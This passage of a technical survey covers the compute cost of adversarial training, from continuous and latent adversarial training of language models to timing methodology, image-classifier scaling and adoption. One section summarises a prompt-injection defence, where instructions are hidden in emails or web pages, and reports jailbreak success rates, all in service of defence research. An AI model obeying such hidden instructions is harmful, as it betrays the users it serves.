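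Researchers only partly understand why continuous adversarial training helps against attacks in real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the question mathematically, but for simplified networks trained on linear regression. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that LAT explores only nearby activations when it adds a vector to them, and real jailbreaks may lie elsewhere.

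### Newer methods

He et al. reduce the computation LAT needs in two ways. They run the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its MLP blocks removed, and they train only a tiny added module. Averaged over three models, this saved 29.6% of the computation per update, and the measured time per update fell by 13 to 32%. However, the faster method was less robust than ordinary LAT. On IMDB film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded against 2% of inputs after ordinary LAT, 8% after CAT, 15% after the faster method and 58% after R2D2, which uses 22 times as much computation per update as LAT. The task is only to classify reviews as positive or negative, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks, let alone to chat models.

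Researchers have also returned to training on adversarial text found by search. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. For each example, the model trains on the strongest of 240 candidate injections. In a test of office-style tasks with up to 800 attempts per task, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier defence. Nine benchmarks showed no noticeable loss of usefulness, possibly because the model has to ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the user's task, so it doesn't learn to refuse.

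Chen and colleagues have released the injections found by their search, so others can train on them without repeating it. This would bring the extra computation per update close to zero, but results from *MixAT* suggest that some robustness may be lost. When the training attacks in *MixAT* came from the original model instead of the model in training, at least one attack worked on 25% of the requests for Zephyr-7B, up from 12.5%, and on 52.5% for Llama3-8B, up from 25%.

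### Tokens per second and gradient passes per update

Images in a data set usually have a fixed size, so batches take about the same time, but texts vary in length. CAT cuts its training texts off at 256 tokens and CAPO at 128, so a CAPO batch may contain half as many tokens. A better measure than batches per second is the number of training tokens processed per second, counting each token once per update and leaving out padding and attack passes.

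Batches per second can understate the slowdown when two methods train on texts of different lengths. Suppose, for illustration, that both methods use batches of 64 texts. Ordinary fine-tuning uses 200 tokens per text and takes 2 seconds per update, while a robust method uses 100 tokens per text and takes 4 seconds. Throughput falls from 0.5 to 0.25 batches per second, a slowdown of 2, but from 6,400 to 1,600 tokens per second, a slowdown of 4. Text length can also be part of the defence. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that training against short adversarial suffixes also protects against much longer ones.

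Tokens per second still depends on the mix of data. With ten attack steps, increasing the share of harmful data from one in eight to one in two raises the slowdown from 2.1 to 4.3, even though the attack on each prompt stays the same. A reported slowdown is therefore of little use unless this share is reported too.

The slowdown also depends on which weights are trained. CAT and CAPO use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A LoRA update skips the gradients for the frozen weights, as an efficient attack step does, so the two take about equally long. In full fine-tuning, an attack step takes two thirds as long as an update. For CAT's mix of data, the slowdown is then 2.1 with LoRA and 1.7 with full fine-tuning. LoRA shortens the whole run but raises the slowdown, because it shortens the updates and not the attack steps.

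The number of gradient passes per update doesn't depend on the hardware, so it is a useful second figure. But it doesn't reflect differences in sequence length, and it doesn't suit attacks that have the model write out full answers. If each of 240 candidates needs a 100-token answer, the model runs 24,000 forward passes, but after the prompt has been read, each pass handles only one new token. For such methods, the number of tokens read and written per training example is a clearer measure.

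### The share of total training compute

Fine-tuning for safety usually comes after a far longer stage of pre-training on general text. If the stage takes a share $\varphi$ of the total compute and the defence slows it down by a factor $s$, the total grows by a factor of

$$1+\varphi\,(s-1).$$

Take an invented model that needs 1,000,000 GPU-hours in all, with 1,000 of them for fine-tuning on refusals. At CAT's slowdown of 2.1, the defence adds 1,100 GPU-hours, or 0.11%. At R2D2's 96, it adds 95,000, or 9.5%. The table gives the increase for other shares:

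| Share of the slowed stage | Slowdown 2.1 | Slowdown 6 | Slowdown 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 11% | 50% | 950% |

Continuous attacks are therefore practical at almost any share of training, while a search that takes as much compute as R2D2's is practical only in a very short stage. The stage can be that short in practice, since R2D2's 128 GPU-hours would add only 0.13% to earlier training that took 100,000 GPU-hours.

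Tuning and testing can take more computing time than the final run. Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours in total. At 20 minutes per prompt, a single GCG test on 40 prompts takes 13.3 GPU-hours, as much as training Zephyr-7B with CAT.

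## How to measure and report the slowdown

The slowdown is a ratio, so a mistake in timing standard training distorts it as much as a mistake in timing the defence. The timing takes only a few lines of code, but both methods have to run under the same conditions.

### Timing an update

A GPU works separately from the program that controls it. The program puts kernels in a queue and moves on before the GPU has run them, so a clock read at that moment shows how long it took to fill the queue. The program therefore has to wait for the GPU before it starts the clock and again before it stops it. In PyTorch:

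```python
for _ in range(50):            # warm-up, not timed
    update()
torch.cuda.synchronize()       # wait for the GPU
start = time.perf_counter()
for _ in range(1000):
    update()
torch.cuda.synchronize()
ms_per_update = time.perf_counter() - start   # seconds per 1,000 updates
```

Here `update()` covers the whole update, including any attack. Forgetting to wait for the GPU can affect the two methods' measured times differently. A training loop that prints the loss after every batch has to wait anyway, so its time is about right, while a loop that prints nothing can look too fast.

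The first batches are slow because the program allocates memory, tries several convolution routines and may compile the network. Suppose compiling takes 60 seconds, a standard update takes 10 milliseconds and an adversarial one takes 80. If compilation is included, the averages over 1,000 batches are 70 and 140 milliseconds, so the measured slowdown is 2 instead of 8. Compilation time belongs on a separate line of the report. Selective methods need extra care because the program may recompile whenever the number of attacked images changes.

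Timing updates on a few dozen batches already in GPU memory measures computation without data loading. If the same updates take longer with the normal data loader, the loader is holding up the GPU, and the report should include both times.

Validation should be outside the timed loop unless the defence can't work without it. One defence, for example, resets the weights when validation accuracy drops, so its validation time should count towards the slowdown.

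Both methods should use the same GPU, batch size, numerical precision and compiler settings. If one method can't run in 16-bit precision, as happened with one of the Lipschitz networks, it makes sense to report two ratios, one with both methods in 32-bit precision and one with each method in its fastest working setting.

### The effect of batch size and data loading

This example uses an invented seven-step PGD defence. A gradient pass takes 10 milliseconds for 100 images and proportionally longer for more. The optimiser adds 10 milliseconds per update, whatever the batch size. The slow loader in the last column takes 45 milliseconds to prepare a batch while the GPU works on the previous one.

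| Batches per second | 100 images per batch | 400 images per batch | 100 images, slow loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50 | 20 | 22.2 |
| PGD, $K=7$ | 11.1 | 3.0 | 11.1 |

The same algorithm has a slowdown of 4.5 in the first column, 6.6 with the larger batch and 2 with the slow loader. The larger batch increases the slowdown because the optimiser takes up a smaller share of a standard update, and the slow loader reduces it because it delays only standard training.

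The ratio of batches per second understates the slowdown when adversarial training uses smaller batches than standard training. If standard training uses 400 images per batch and PGD uses 100, a ratio of 1.8 in batches per second is a ratio of 7.2 in images per second.

### A baseline that is slower than it needs to be

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, train Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Their slowest training defence adds noise to the inputs, combined 60% of the time with a one-step attack. They timed it on one A100 GPU, averaging over 100 batches:

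| Data | Standard training (ms per batch) | Robust training (ms per batch) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.48 | 4.69 | 1.89 |
| Wine Quality | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| California Housing | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

On the three tabular data sets, robust training appears faster than standard training. Running an attack can't save time, so the difference must come from the code or the measurement. Arce and colleagues point out that they hadn't optimised standard training as extensively as robust training, which may explain the result. The networks for these data sets have only two hidden layers of 16 units, so most of the 0.7 milliseconds is probably fixed overhead, and a small inefficiency in the standard code could add more time than the attack does.

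The problem is easy to spot here because the slowdown falls below 1. If the standard code was also inefficient on MNIST, the slowdown of 1.89 is too low as well, but it looks plausible. One way to check is to run the defence's own code with the attack switched off. This run should take as long as standard training, and if it is faster, it is a better baseline.

### Other measures of cost

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, argue that no single measure of cost is sufficient, because each leaves out something that another includes. They recommend reporting all the available measures and limiting claims to the setup tested. For robust training, the main options are:

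| Measure | What a fair comparison holds fixed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Batches per second | Hardware, software and batch size | Number of updates |
| Examples per second | Hardware, software and size of each example | Number of examples needed |
| Gradient passes | Network that each pass goes through | Differences in time between passes |
| Floating-point operations | Rule for counting operations | Memory access and parallel execution |
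| GPU-hours | Type of GPU | Waiting time when many GPUs share the work |
| Energy | Parts of the machine included | Waiting time and price of hardware |
| Peak memory | Batch size, hardware and software | Time |
| Time to a target | Target, attack and hardware | Anything beyond the target |

Each of these measures can rank two methods wrongly. IBP, for example, processes more batches per second than seven-step PGD, but its full CIFAR-10 schedule takes much longer than a PGD run of the usual length. Batches per second also depends on whether replays count as new batches.

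Examples per second corrects for differences in batch size but not in the amount of training data. Suppose a pruning method trains on half the examples and takes 20% longer on each. It processes fewer examples per second than ordinary adversarial training but finishes in 60% of the time.

The number of gradient passes doesn't depend on hardware, but it doesn't account for network size. Xiao and Zheng's defence makes 14 passes per batch, 13 of them through a small network, while their ordinary adversarial training probably made eight through the ResNet-18. Going by the number of passes, their defence would take 1.75 times as long as adversarial training, but it took less than a fifth of the time.

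Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a network performs, accounts for the network's size but not for how quickly the hardware can do the work. Dehghani and colleagues compared vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on Google's TPU chips. A model with 12 wide layers needed more operations per image than one with 32 narrow layers (4.44 billion versus 2.98 billion) but took less time (0.35 milliseconds versus 0.43), because more of its operations could run in parallel. The two were about equally accurate. The same problem can arise when comparing a long attack with a method that processes many copies of an image at once.

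Papers also differ in whether they count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of efficient training, notes that FLOPs have no universal definition. *The Framework Tax* (2023), which studies the speed of language models in use, finds that operation counts often fail to predict real efficiency.

GPU-hours are hard to compare without knowing the type of GPU. In *MixAT*, the same training of Zephyr-7B took 8.0 A100-hours but only 2.1 H200-hours. At that rate, LAT's 1.7 H200-hours correspond to about 6.5 A100-hours, which is more than the 5.7 A100-hours for training on paraphrases alone. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that GPU-hours also depend on the number of GPUs, since several GPUs rarely divide the work perfectly.

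Energy measurements can mislead if they cover only the GPU. Suppose the GPU draws 300 watts for 10 hours with one method and 200 watts for 14 hours with another. It uses 3.0 kilowatt-hours with the first method and 2.8 with the second. If the rest of the server draws 400 watts, the second method uses more energy in total, at 8.4 kilowatt-hours compared with 7.0 for the first.

Peak memory determines whether a method fits on a GPU, but it is a poor predictor of training time. In Pan and Yao's Tiny ImageNet runs, FGSM-PGI used about four times as much memory as PGD training but took about 40% as long.

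### Reference system time

Researchers often train on shared computers with different GPUs, which makes their run times hard to compare. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, propose timing each method once on a chosen reference machine, averaged over 1,000 updates. The reference system time of any run is then

$$T_{\text{ref}} = U\,t_{\text{ref}},$$

where $U$ is the number of updates and $t_{\text{ref}}$ is the time per update on the reference machine. A run of 30,000 updates at 90 milliseconds each counts as 45 minutes, even if the actual run took two hours on an older GPU. When the time per update changes during training, as with CROWN-IBP, each phase needs its own $t_{\text{ref}}$.

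Kaddour and colleagues used this measure to test several methods that promise faster language-model training. Two of them select which texts to train on, much as selective adversarial training chooses which images to attack. They gave each method 12 hours of reference time to train a version of the language model BERT, then tested it on a set of language tasks called GLUE. They also ran a comparison in which selecting the texts was free, so every method made the same number of updates:

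| Method | Score after 12 hours | Score with free selection | Actual time with free selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8 | 77.8 | 1 |
| Selective backprop | 76.6 | 77.9 | about 1.7 times the baseline |
| RHO loss | 76.5 | 77.2 | about 5.3 times the baseline |

Selective backprop looks as good as the baseline when both get the same number of updates, but it scores about a point lower when both get the same training time, because selection takes up part of that time.

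The learning-rate schedule can also make a comparison unfair. Networks usually reach their best accuracy only after the learning rate has dropped to its final value. Suppose a PGD run is scheduled for eight hours and a faster method finishes in two. Stopping the PGD run after two hours would end it while its learning rate is still high. The fair comparison is a PGD run scheduled to finish in two hours, with the learning rate falling over that period.

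Reference system time puts runs from different machines on a common scale, but it still gives the slowdown on the reference machine. The slowdown may be quite different on a GPU with more idle capacity.

### Time to a target robust accuracy

Measuring how long a method takes to reach a fixed accuracy avoids the question of how many updates it needs. DAWNBench, a public competition that ran from November 2017 to April 2018, did this for ordinary training. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) reports that the ImageNet target was 93% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct class had to be among the network's five best guesses for 93% of images. Entrants who rented cloud hardware also reported the cost in dollars, which makes different types of GPU comparable, at least until prices change.

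AlgoPerf, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), is stricter. Every entry runs on the same hardware, and the measured time includes any task-specific tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of its first competition, explains that entrants may choose their own batch size for each task. Batches per second would therefore be useless for comparing entries. The score for a task is the median of the best times from five separate studies, so one lucky run can't determine it.

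*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) gives the current targets and time limits for nine tasks. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, must reach an error rate of 22.569% within 49,918 seconds, or about 14 hours. Algorithms that tune themselves get 1.5 times as long. None of the nine targets measures robust accuracy, so a version for adversarial training would have to add a robust accuracy target, a named attack and a perturbation budget.

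When methods are ranked by how long they take to reach a target accuracy, the choice of target can decide the ranking. Pan and Yao's NuAT network scored 50.10% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 2,937 seconds of training, and LIET scored 49.99% after 2,605 seconds. Only NuAT reaches a target of 50%, but both reach 49.9%, and LIET is faster. The accuracy gap is smaller than either method's standard deviation across seeds, so neither target gives a reliable ranking. The times are for complete runs, so either network might have reached the target earlier.

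The comparison also depends on the attack used to test the network. AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch, so in practice one would use PGD to find when the network reaches the target and AutoAttack to confirm it. Without that confirmation, a network that resists only PGD could win the comparison. Dehghani and colleagues warn that reaching one target twice as fast does not imply the same advantage for a slightly higher target or a different network.

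### Uncertainty in the slowdown

All the batches in one run share the same conditions, so even an average over thousands of them doesn't measure how much times vary between runs. Kaddour and colleagues mention background processes and changes in the GPU's clock rate as reasons why times vary even on the same hardware. Measuring this variation requires restarting the program several times.

Let $t_s$ and $t_d$ be the average times per update for standard training and the defence over several runs. The standard error of each average is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the slowdown $S=t_d/t_s$ is approximately

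$$\mathrm{SE}(S) \approx S\sqrt{\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(t_s)}{t_s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(t_d)}{t_d}\right)^2}.$$

An error of 1% in each time therefore gives an error of about 1.4% in the slowdown.

Running the two methods in pairs, one straight after the other, usually gives a more precise answer. If the GPU is running a little slowly that day, both times go up and the ratio barely changes. Here are five invented pairs:

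| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ms) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 20.2 |
| Defence (ms) | 90.0 | 92.5 | 88.7 | 94.1 | 90.5 |
| Slowdown | 4.50 | 4.53 | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.48 |

The average slowdown across the five pairs of runs is 4.50, with a 95% interval of 4.47 to 4.52 calculated from the five ratios. Treating the ten runs as independent gives an interval of 4.34 to 4.65, about five times as wide. The order of the two runs should alternate from one pair to the next, in case the GPU slows down as it heats up.

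Rounding adds uncertainty when the published times are short. Gowal and colleagues' rounded times give IBP a slowdown of 2.3, but the unrounded times could give anything from 2.2 to 2.4. Rounding can't explain the values below 1 in Arce and colleagues' table.

Differences between data sets need to be treated separately from measurement error. The four slowdowns in that table average 1.16 with a standard deviation of 0.49, but "1.16 ± 0.49" would describe neither MNIST nor the tabular data. More timing runs would make each slowdown more precise but wouldn't bring the four closer together, because the networks and inputs differ. The standard deviation across data sets shows how much the slowdown depends on the task, while the error in each measurement needs its own interval.

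Averaging the throughputs before dividing also gives faster data sets more weight. Suppose standard training processes 1,000 batches per second on one data set and 100 on another, and the defence processes 100 and 50. The slowdowns are 10 and 2, with a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 4.5, but dividing the average throughputs gives 7.3. Bertsimas and colleagues' averages over 46 data sets, which give a ratio of 158 for PGD training, have the same problem. Without the separate throughputs, readers can't tell how close that ratio is to the slowdown on a typical data set.

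### A reporting template

A report should first state what both methods share, including the network, data, perturbation budget, number and type of GPUs, software versions, numerical precision and compiler settings. A table can then give the rest, always with a row for standard training. The entries below are invented and use the five pairs of timings above:

| | Standard training | PGD training |
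|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 100 | 100 |
| Attack steps per update | 0 | 7 |
| Gradient passes per update | 1 | 8 |
| Time per update, without data loading | 20.3 ms | 91.2 ms |
| Batches per second | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| Slowdown, with 95% interval | 1 | 4.50 (4.47 to 4.52) |
| Slowdown with data loading | 1 | 4.4 |
| Updates in the final run | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Computing time of the final run | 10 minutes | 68 minutes |
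| Tuning runs before the final run | 8 | 12 |
| Peak memory | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, three seeds | 0.0% | 48.1 ± 0.3% |

The final run takes 6.8 times as long because PGD training also makes more updates. If the tuning runs differ in length from the final run, a paper should also report their total time.

Certified defences also need rows for certified accuracy and the time to certify one input. If a defence adds computation when the network is in use, the table should include prediction time. One of Arce and colleagues' defences leaves training unchanged, so its slowdown is 1, but classifying an MNIST image takes 2,470 milliseconds instead of 1.60.

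## Total training budgets and adoption

An eightfold slowdown adds seven minutes to a one-minute training run and seven weeks to a one-week run. How much an organisation pays for robust training therefore depends on how long its standard run takes, how often it repeats that run, and how much computing the trained network uses afterwards.

### Robust training on ImageNet, 2018 to 2020

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and at first only laboratories with large clusters could run adversarial training on it. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 128 V100 GPUs to train against 30-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They trained for 110 epochs in batches of 4,096 images, which took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152. The ResNet-101 run made about 34,400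 updates, so the cluster processed one batch about every four seconds.

The paper doesn't give a time for standard training. With 30 attack steps, adversarial training is predicted to take 31 times as long as standard training, or 21 times as long if the code skips the parameter gradients, so a standard run on the same cluster would have taken between 1.2 and 1.8 hours.

By early 2020, a single machine with four consumer GPUs could train a robust ImageNet classifier overnight. Free training, which uses each gradient pass for both the attack and the update, took Shafahi and colleagues about 50 hours on four P100 GPUs. Single-step adversarial training from a random start took Wong and colleagues 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs.

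| Training run | Budget | GPU-hours | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, PGD, $K=30$, ResNet-152 | 16 | 6,656 | 62.3% | 39.2% (targeted) |
| Shafahi and colleagues, PGD, $K=2$, ResNet-50 | 4 | 696 | 64.1% | 36.4% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, Free, $m=4$, ResNet-50 | 4 | 201 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM, ResNet-50 | 4 | 49 | 55.5% | 30.2% |
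| Wong and colleagues, Free, $m=4$, ResNet-50 | 2 | 209 | 64.4% | 43.3% |
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM, ResNet-50 | 2 | 49 | 60.9% | 43.4% |

GPU-hours fell by a factor of 137 from the top row to the bottom one, but the rows describe different problems. Xie and colleagues trained a network with three times as many layers against a much larger perturbation budget. Their test attack took 2,000 steps but was targeted, so it had to push each image into one randomly chosen wrong class. The attacks in the other rows had the easier goal of causing any mistake.

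The gap is also large in gradient passes per training image. Xie and colleagues used 31 passes in each of 110 epochs, or 3,410 in total, while free training used 92 and the single-step run used 30. Wong and colleagues did the single-step run on small images for six epochs, larger ones for six more, and full-size ones for only the last three, so many of the 30 passes were on shrunken images. An epoch took 20 minutes at the start and 96 at the end, so the number of images processed per second fell almost fivefold.

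Part of the single-step run's speed advantage over Free training comes from its use of mixed-precision arithmetic. Free training took 209 GPU-hours with 32-bit arithmetic but 155 with mixed precision. When both methods used mixed precision, the single-step run was 3.2 times faster rather than 4.3.

Two-step PGD training took 3.5 times as long as Free training, but the network was 4.5 points more robust and 4 points more accurate on unaltered images. Shafahi and colleagues got nearly the same improvement by using Free training on a ResNet-152, which took 2.4 times as long as on the ResNet-50. This takes less training time than two-step PGD, but the deeper network makes every later prediction slower.

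Published training times for the same method also vary widely. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) lists 127.7 hours for Free training with $m=4$ on ImageNet, about two and a half times the earlier figures. It also reports a higher robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2, 48.3% compared with 43.4%, so the setups may have differed in more than hardware.

### Larger networks and synthetic images

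Since then, the most robust models have mostly come from training bigger networks for longer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares human vision with robust classifiers, using three large modern networks (ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs at a perturbation budget of 4. Even with one attack step per batch, 300 epochs require 600 gradient passes per image, 20 times as many as the single-step run of Wong and colleagues.

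Few people have to repeat such a run, because RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, also distributes trained networks. In February 2025, three of its 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models were built on the finished ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L networks instead of being trained from scratch.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have enlarged it with images from generative models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It reached 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The best PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the FastAT Benchmark, which forbids extra data, reached 50.49%. The WideResNet scored 23 points higher, but it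 used about 100 times as many training samples and had roughly 33 times as many parameters.

For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues find that the training loop needs about

$$C \approx 7822\,ND$$

floating-point operations. The usual estimate for language models is $6ND$. The constant is so large partly because ten-step TRADES takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image, and partly because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image, which works out at about 290 operations per parameter in a forward pass. Going by the sizes they list for similar networks, the WideResNet-94-16 has about 365 million parameters. The formula then gives $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, in line with their own figure of over $10^{21}$. Generating the synthetic images takes further computing that the formula leaves out.

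Some of the gain from synthetic data may not be real robustness. Pan and Yao warn that with hundreds of millions of generated images, the training data can resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores, so their benchmark excludes such data. It's hard to say how many of the 23 points this affects, because the larger network also contributed.

### What more compute would buy

To predict the effect of scale, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the adversarial loss with the formula

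$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the next shrinks as the data set grows. The floor $E'$ remains however large both become. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so better image generators lower the loss at the same compute. The formula was fitted to training runs on images from four generators of different quality, and it also predicted the loss for two other generators.

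Minimising the loss at a fixed compute $C$ gives the best split between network size and data:

$$N^* \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.52}.$$

With ten times the compute, a network should be about 3.0 times as large and train on 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The smaller network also needs less than a third as many operations per prediction.

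The outlook for further scaling is poor. The fitted scaling law levels off at about 90% accuracy even with perfect synthetic data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 current GPUs.

The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations assumes that the fitted law holds at four billion times the compute of the largest run in the fit, which used about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, $10^{27}$ operations is still about 700,000 times the compute of the paper's best network, so more efficient methods seem much more promising than bigger budgets.

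The estimate of human performance is less reliable. Three members of the research team looked at only the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, so the 90% figure assumes that they would have classified all the others correctly. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. If that is right, about 7% of the benchmark has no sensible correct answer after the attack, and no amount of training should be expected to fix this.

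### Hyperparameter search and retraining

The total training budget includes more than the final run. Bartoldson and colleagues' 238 training runs used a total of more than $10^{22}$ operations, at least seven times as many as it took to train their best network. They did most of those runs to fit the scaling law, but someone tuning a defence for a new data set also has to train many networks and keep one.

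When training takes a lot of compute, researchers often scale back the experiment. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) used settings similar to its CIFAR-10 ones for ImageNet because of the computation involved, and acknowledges that tuning could improve the results. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used Tiny ImageNet instead of ImageNet because only one GPU was available. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack on ImageNet from ten steps to three. By the simple count, this reduces the passes per batch from 11 to 4, but the experiment also doubled the number of epochs, so the total number of passes fell by only 27%. Limited compute can therefore lead to a weaker attack or an untuned network, which a table of GPU-hours won't show.

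A spam filter or fraud detector may need retraining every week because its inputs keep changing, and each retraining repeats the extra time that adversarial training takes. In *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Bhat, Tsipras and Madry (2019) consider adversarial training especially impractical for such uses, and they cut the training time for an MNIST network from 4 hours to 9 minutes.

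Some of that speedup came from using fewer attack steps, but training with too few leaves a network vulnerable to attacks computed on other networks. The network trained with one step classified 98.55% of test images correctly when a one-step attack was computed on the network itself, but only 27.16% when the attack was computed on a different, more robust network. The network trained with eight steps remained robust in both tests.

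The rest came from running the attack and the training on separate GPUs at the same time. Ordinary adversarial training alternates between them, because each attack uses the latest weights and each update uses the examples the attack produces. Bhat and colleagues ran both without waiting, so the network trained on adversarial examples made for a slightly older version of itself. Training sped up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. This helps when a model is needed quickly, but it saves hardly any GPU-hours, because more GPUs run for a shorter time.

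### Training cost against run-time cost

An organisation can also use standard training and protect the network while it is in use, for example with a filter that checks every input for signs of an attack. Robust training mostly adds computing time before deployment, whereas a filter adds a little to every prediction. Which option takes less computing time overall depends on how much the network is used.

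Suppose standard training takes $G$ GPU-hours and the defence has a slowdown of $s$. The extra training cost is $G(s-1)$. If a filter adds a share $r$ to the computing time for predictions, the two cost the same when the network has used

$$I^* = \frac{G(s-1)}{r}$$

With $G=100$, $s=4$ and $r=0.1$, robust training adds 300 GPU-hours. The filter adds less than that until predictions have used 3,000 GPU-hours, and more afterwards.

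If the organisation retrains the network from scratch, it pays the 300 GPU-hours each time, and each version has to reach 3,000 GPU-hours of predictions before the next one replaces it:

| Retraining | Extra training per year (GPU-hours) | Break-even predictions per year (GPU-hours) | GPUs running predictions day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 300 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Every month | 3,600 | 36,000 | 4 |
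| Every week | 15,600 | 156,000 | 18 |
| Every day | 109,500 | 1,095,000 | 125 |

For a network retrained once a year, robust training recovers its cost even if a single, mostly idle GPU handles all the predictions. With daily retraining, only a very large service would save money. Starting each new version from the previous robust network instead of from scratch would reduce the usage needed to break even, as long as a short update preserves the robustness.

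Tuning can be included in the same way. If standard training needs $n_s$ complete runs, counting the tuning runs, and robust training needs $n_d$, the extra cost is

$$G\,(s\,n_d - n_s).$$

With 13 robust runs and 9 standard ones, robust training takes 4,300 more GPU-hours than standard training, and the break-even point rises from 3,000 to 43,000. The four additional tuning runs account for much of the difference because each takes four times as long as a standard run.

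Extra training can also reduce the compute needed for predictions. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute. In the example, that would add 40 GPU-hours to the robust run's 400. If the smaller network makes predictions in half the time, it saves those 40 GPU-hours over a set of predictions that would have taken the larger network 80.

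All of this assumes that the filter and the robust network protect equally well, which may not be true. Shafahi and colleagues mention three earlier ImageNet defences whose accuracy fell below 1% under stronger attacks at a perturbation budget of 2. At least two of them altered the image before classification, for instance by removing noise. An attacker who knows about a filter can look for inputs that get past both it and the network. If the filter fails against such attacks, the compute it saves doesn't justify using it, whatever the number of predictions.

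### Is cost what keeps robust training out of use?

Researchers who work on faster methods often say that the computation required limits the use of adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues write that "few can afford to adopt it because of its high computation cost", and *Generalist++* still attributes its limited use on large data sets to the computation required. The compromises in the ImageNet experiments above support this explanation for research, but they are much weaker evidence about companies, which may have more GPUs and different reasons for not using a method.

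The compute required does not convincingly explain the limited adoption of adversarial training for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained a moderately robust CIFAR-10 classifier in 6 minutes on one GPU, and many commercial models are no larger. For ordinary photographs, developers can download a robust ImageNet classifier without doing any robust training themselves.

Starting from a finished model makes adversarial training feasible even for some very large models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes the adversarial fine-tuning of a 20-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. The run used one machine with four H100 GPUs, two attack steps, and 9,000 updates on batches of 24 samples. That is 216,000 samples in total, about a sixth of one pass through ImageNet. The paper gives quick training as one reason for the small batches and the short attack.

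Surveys of practitioners suggest that adoption depends more on knowledge and perceived threat than on training cost. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. They worried most about data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and adversarial training against small input changes does little to prevent it. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences in place if they had been exposed to attacks or expected to become a target.

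Neither survey separately measures the effect of adversarial training's extra computation on adoption, so it may still be one reason organisations don't use the method. An organisation that has never seriously considered adversarial training wouldn't name the extra computation as an obstacle, but might well find it to be one later. Still, if most organisations don't expect this kind of attack, a faster training method alone won't change what they do.

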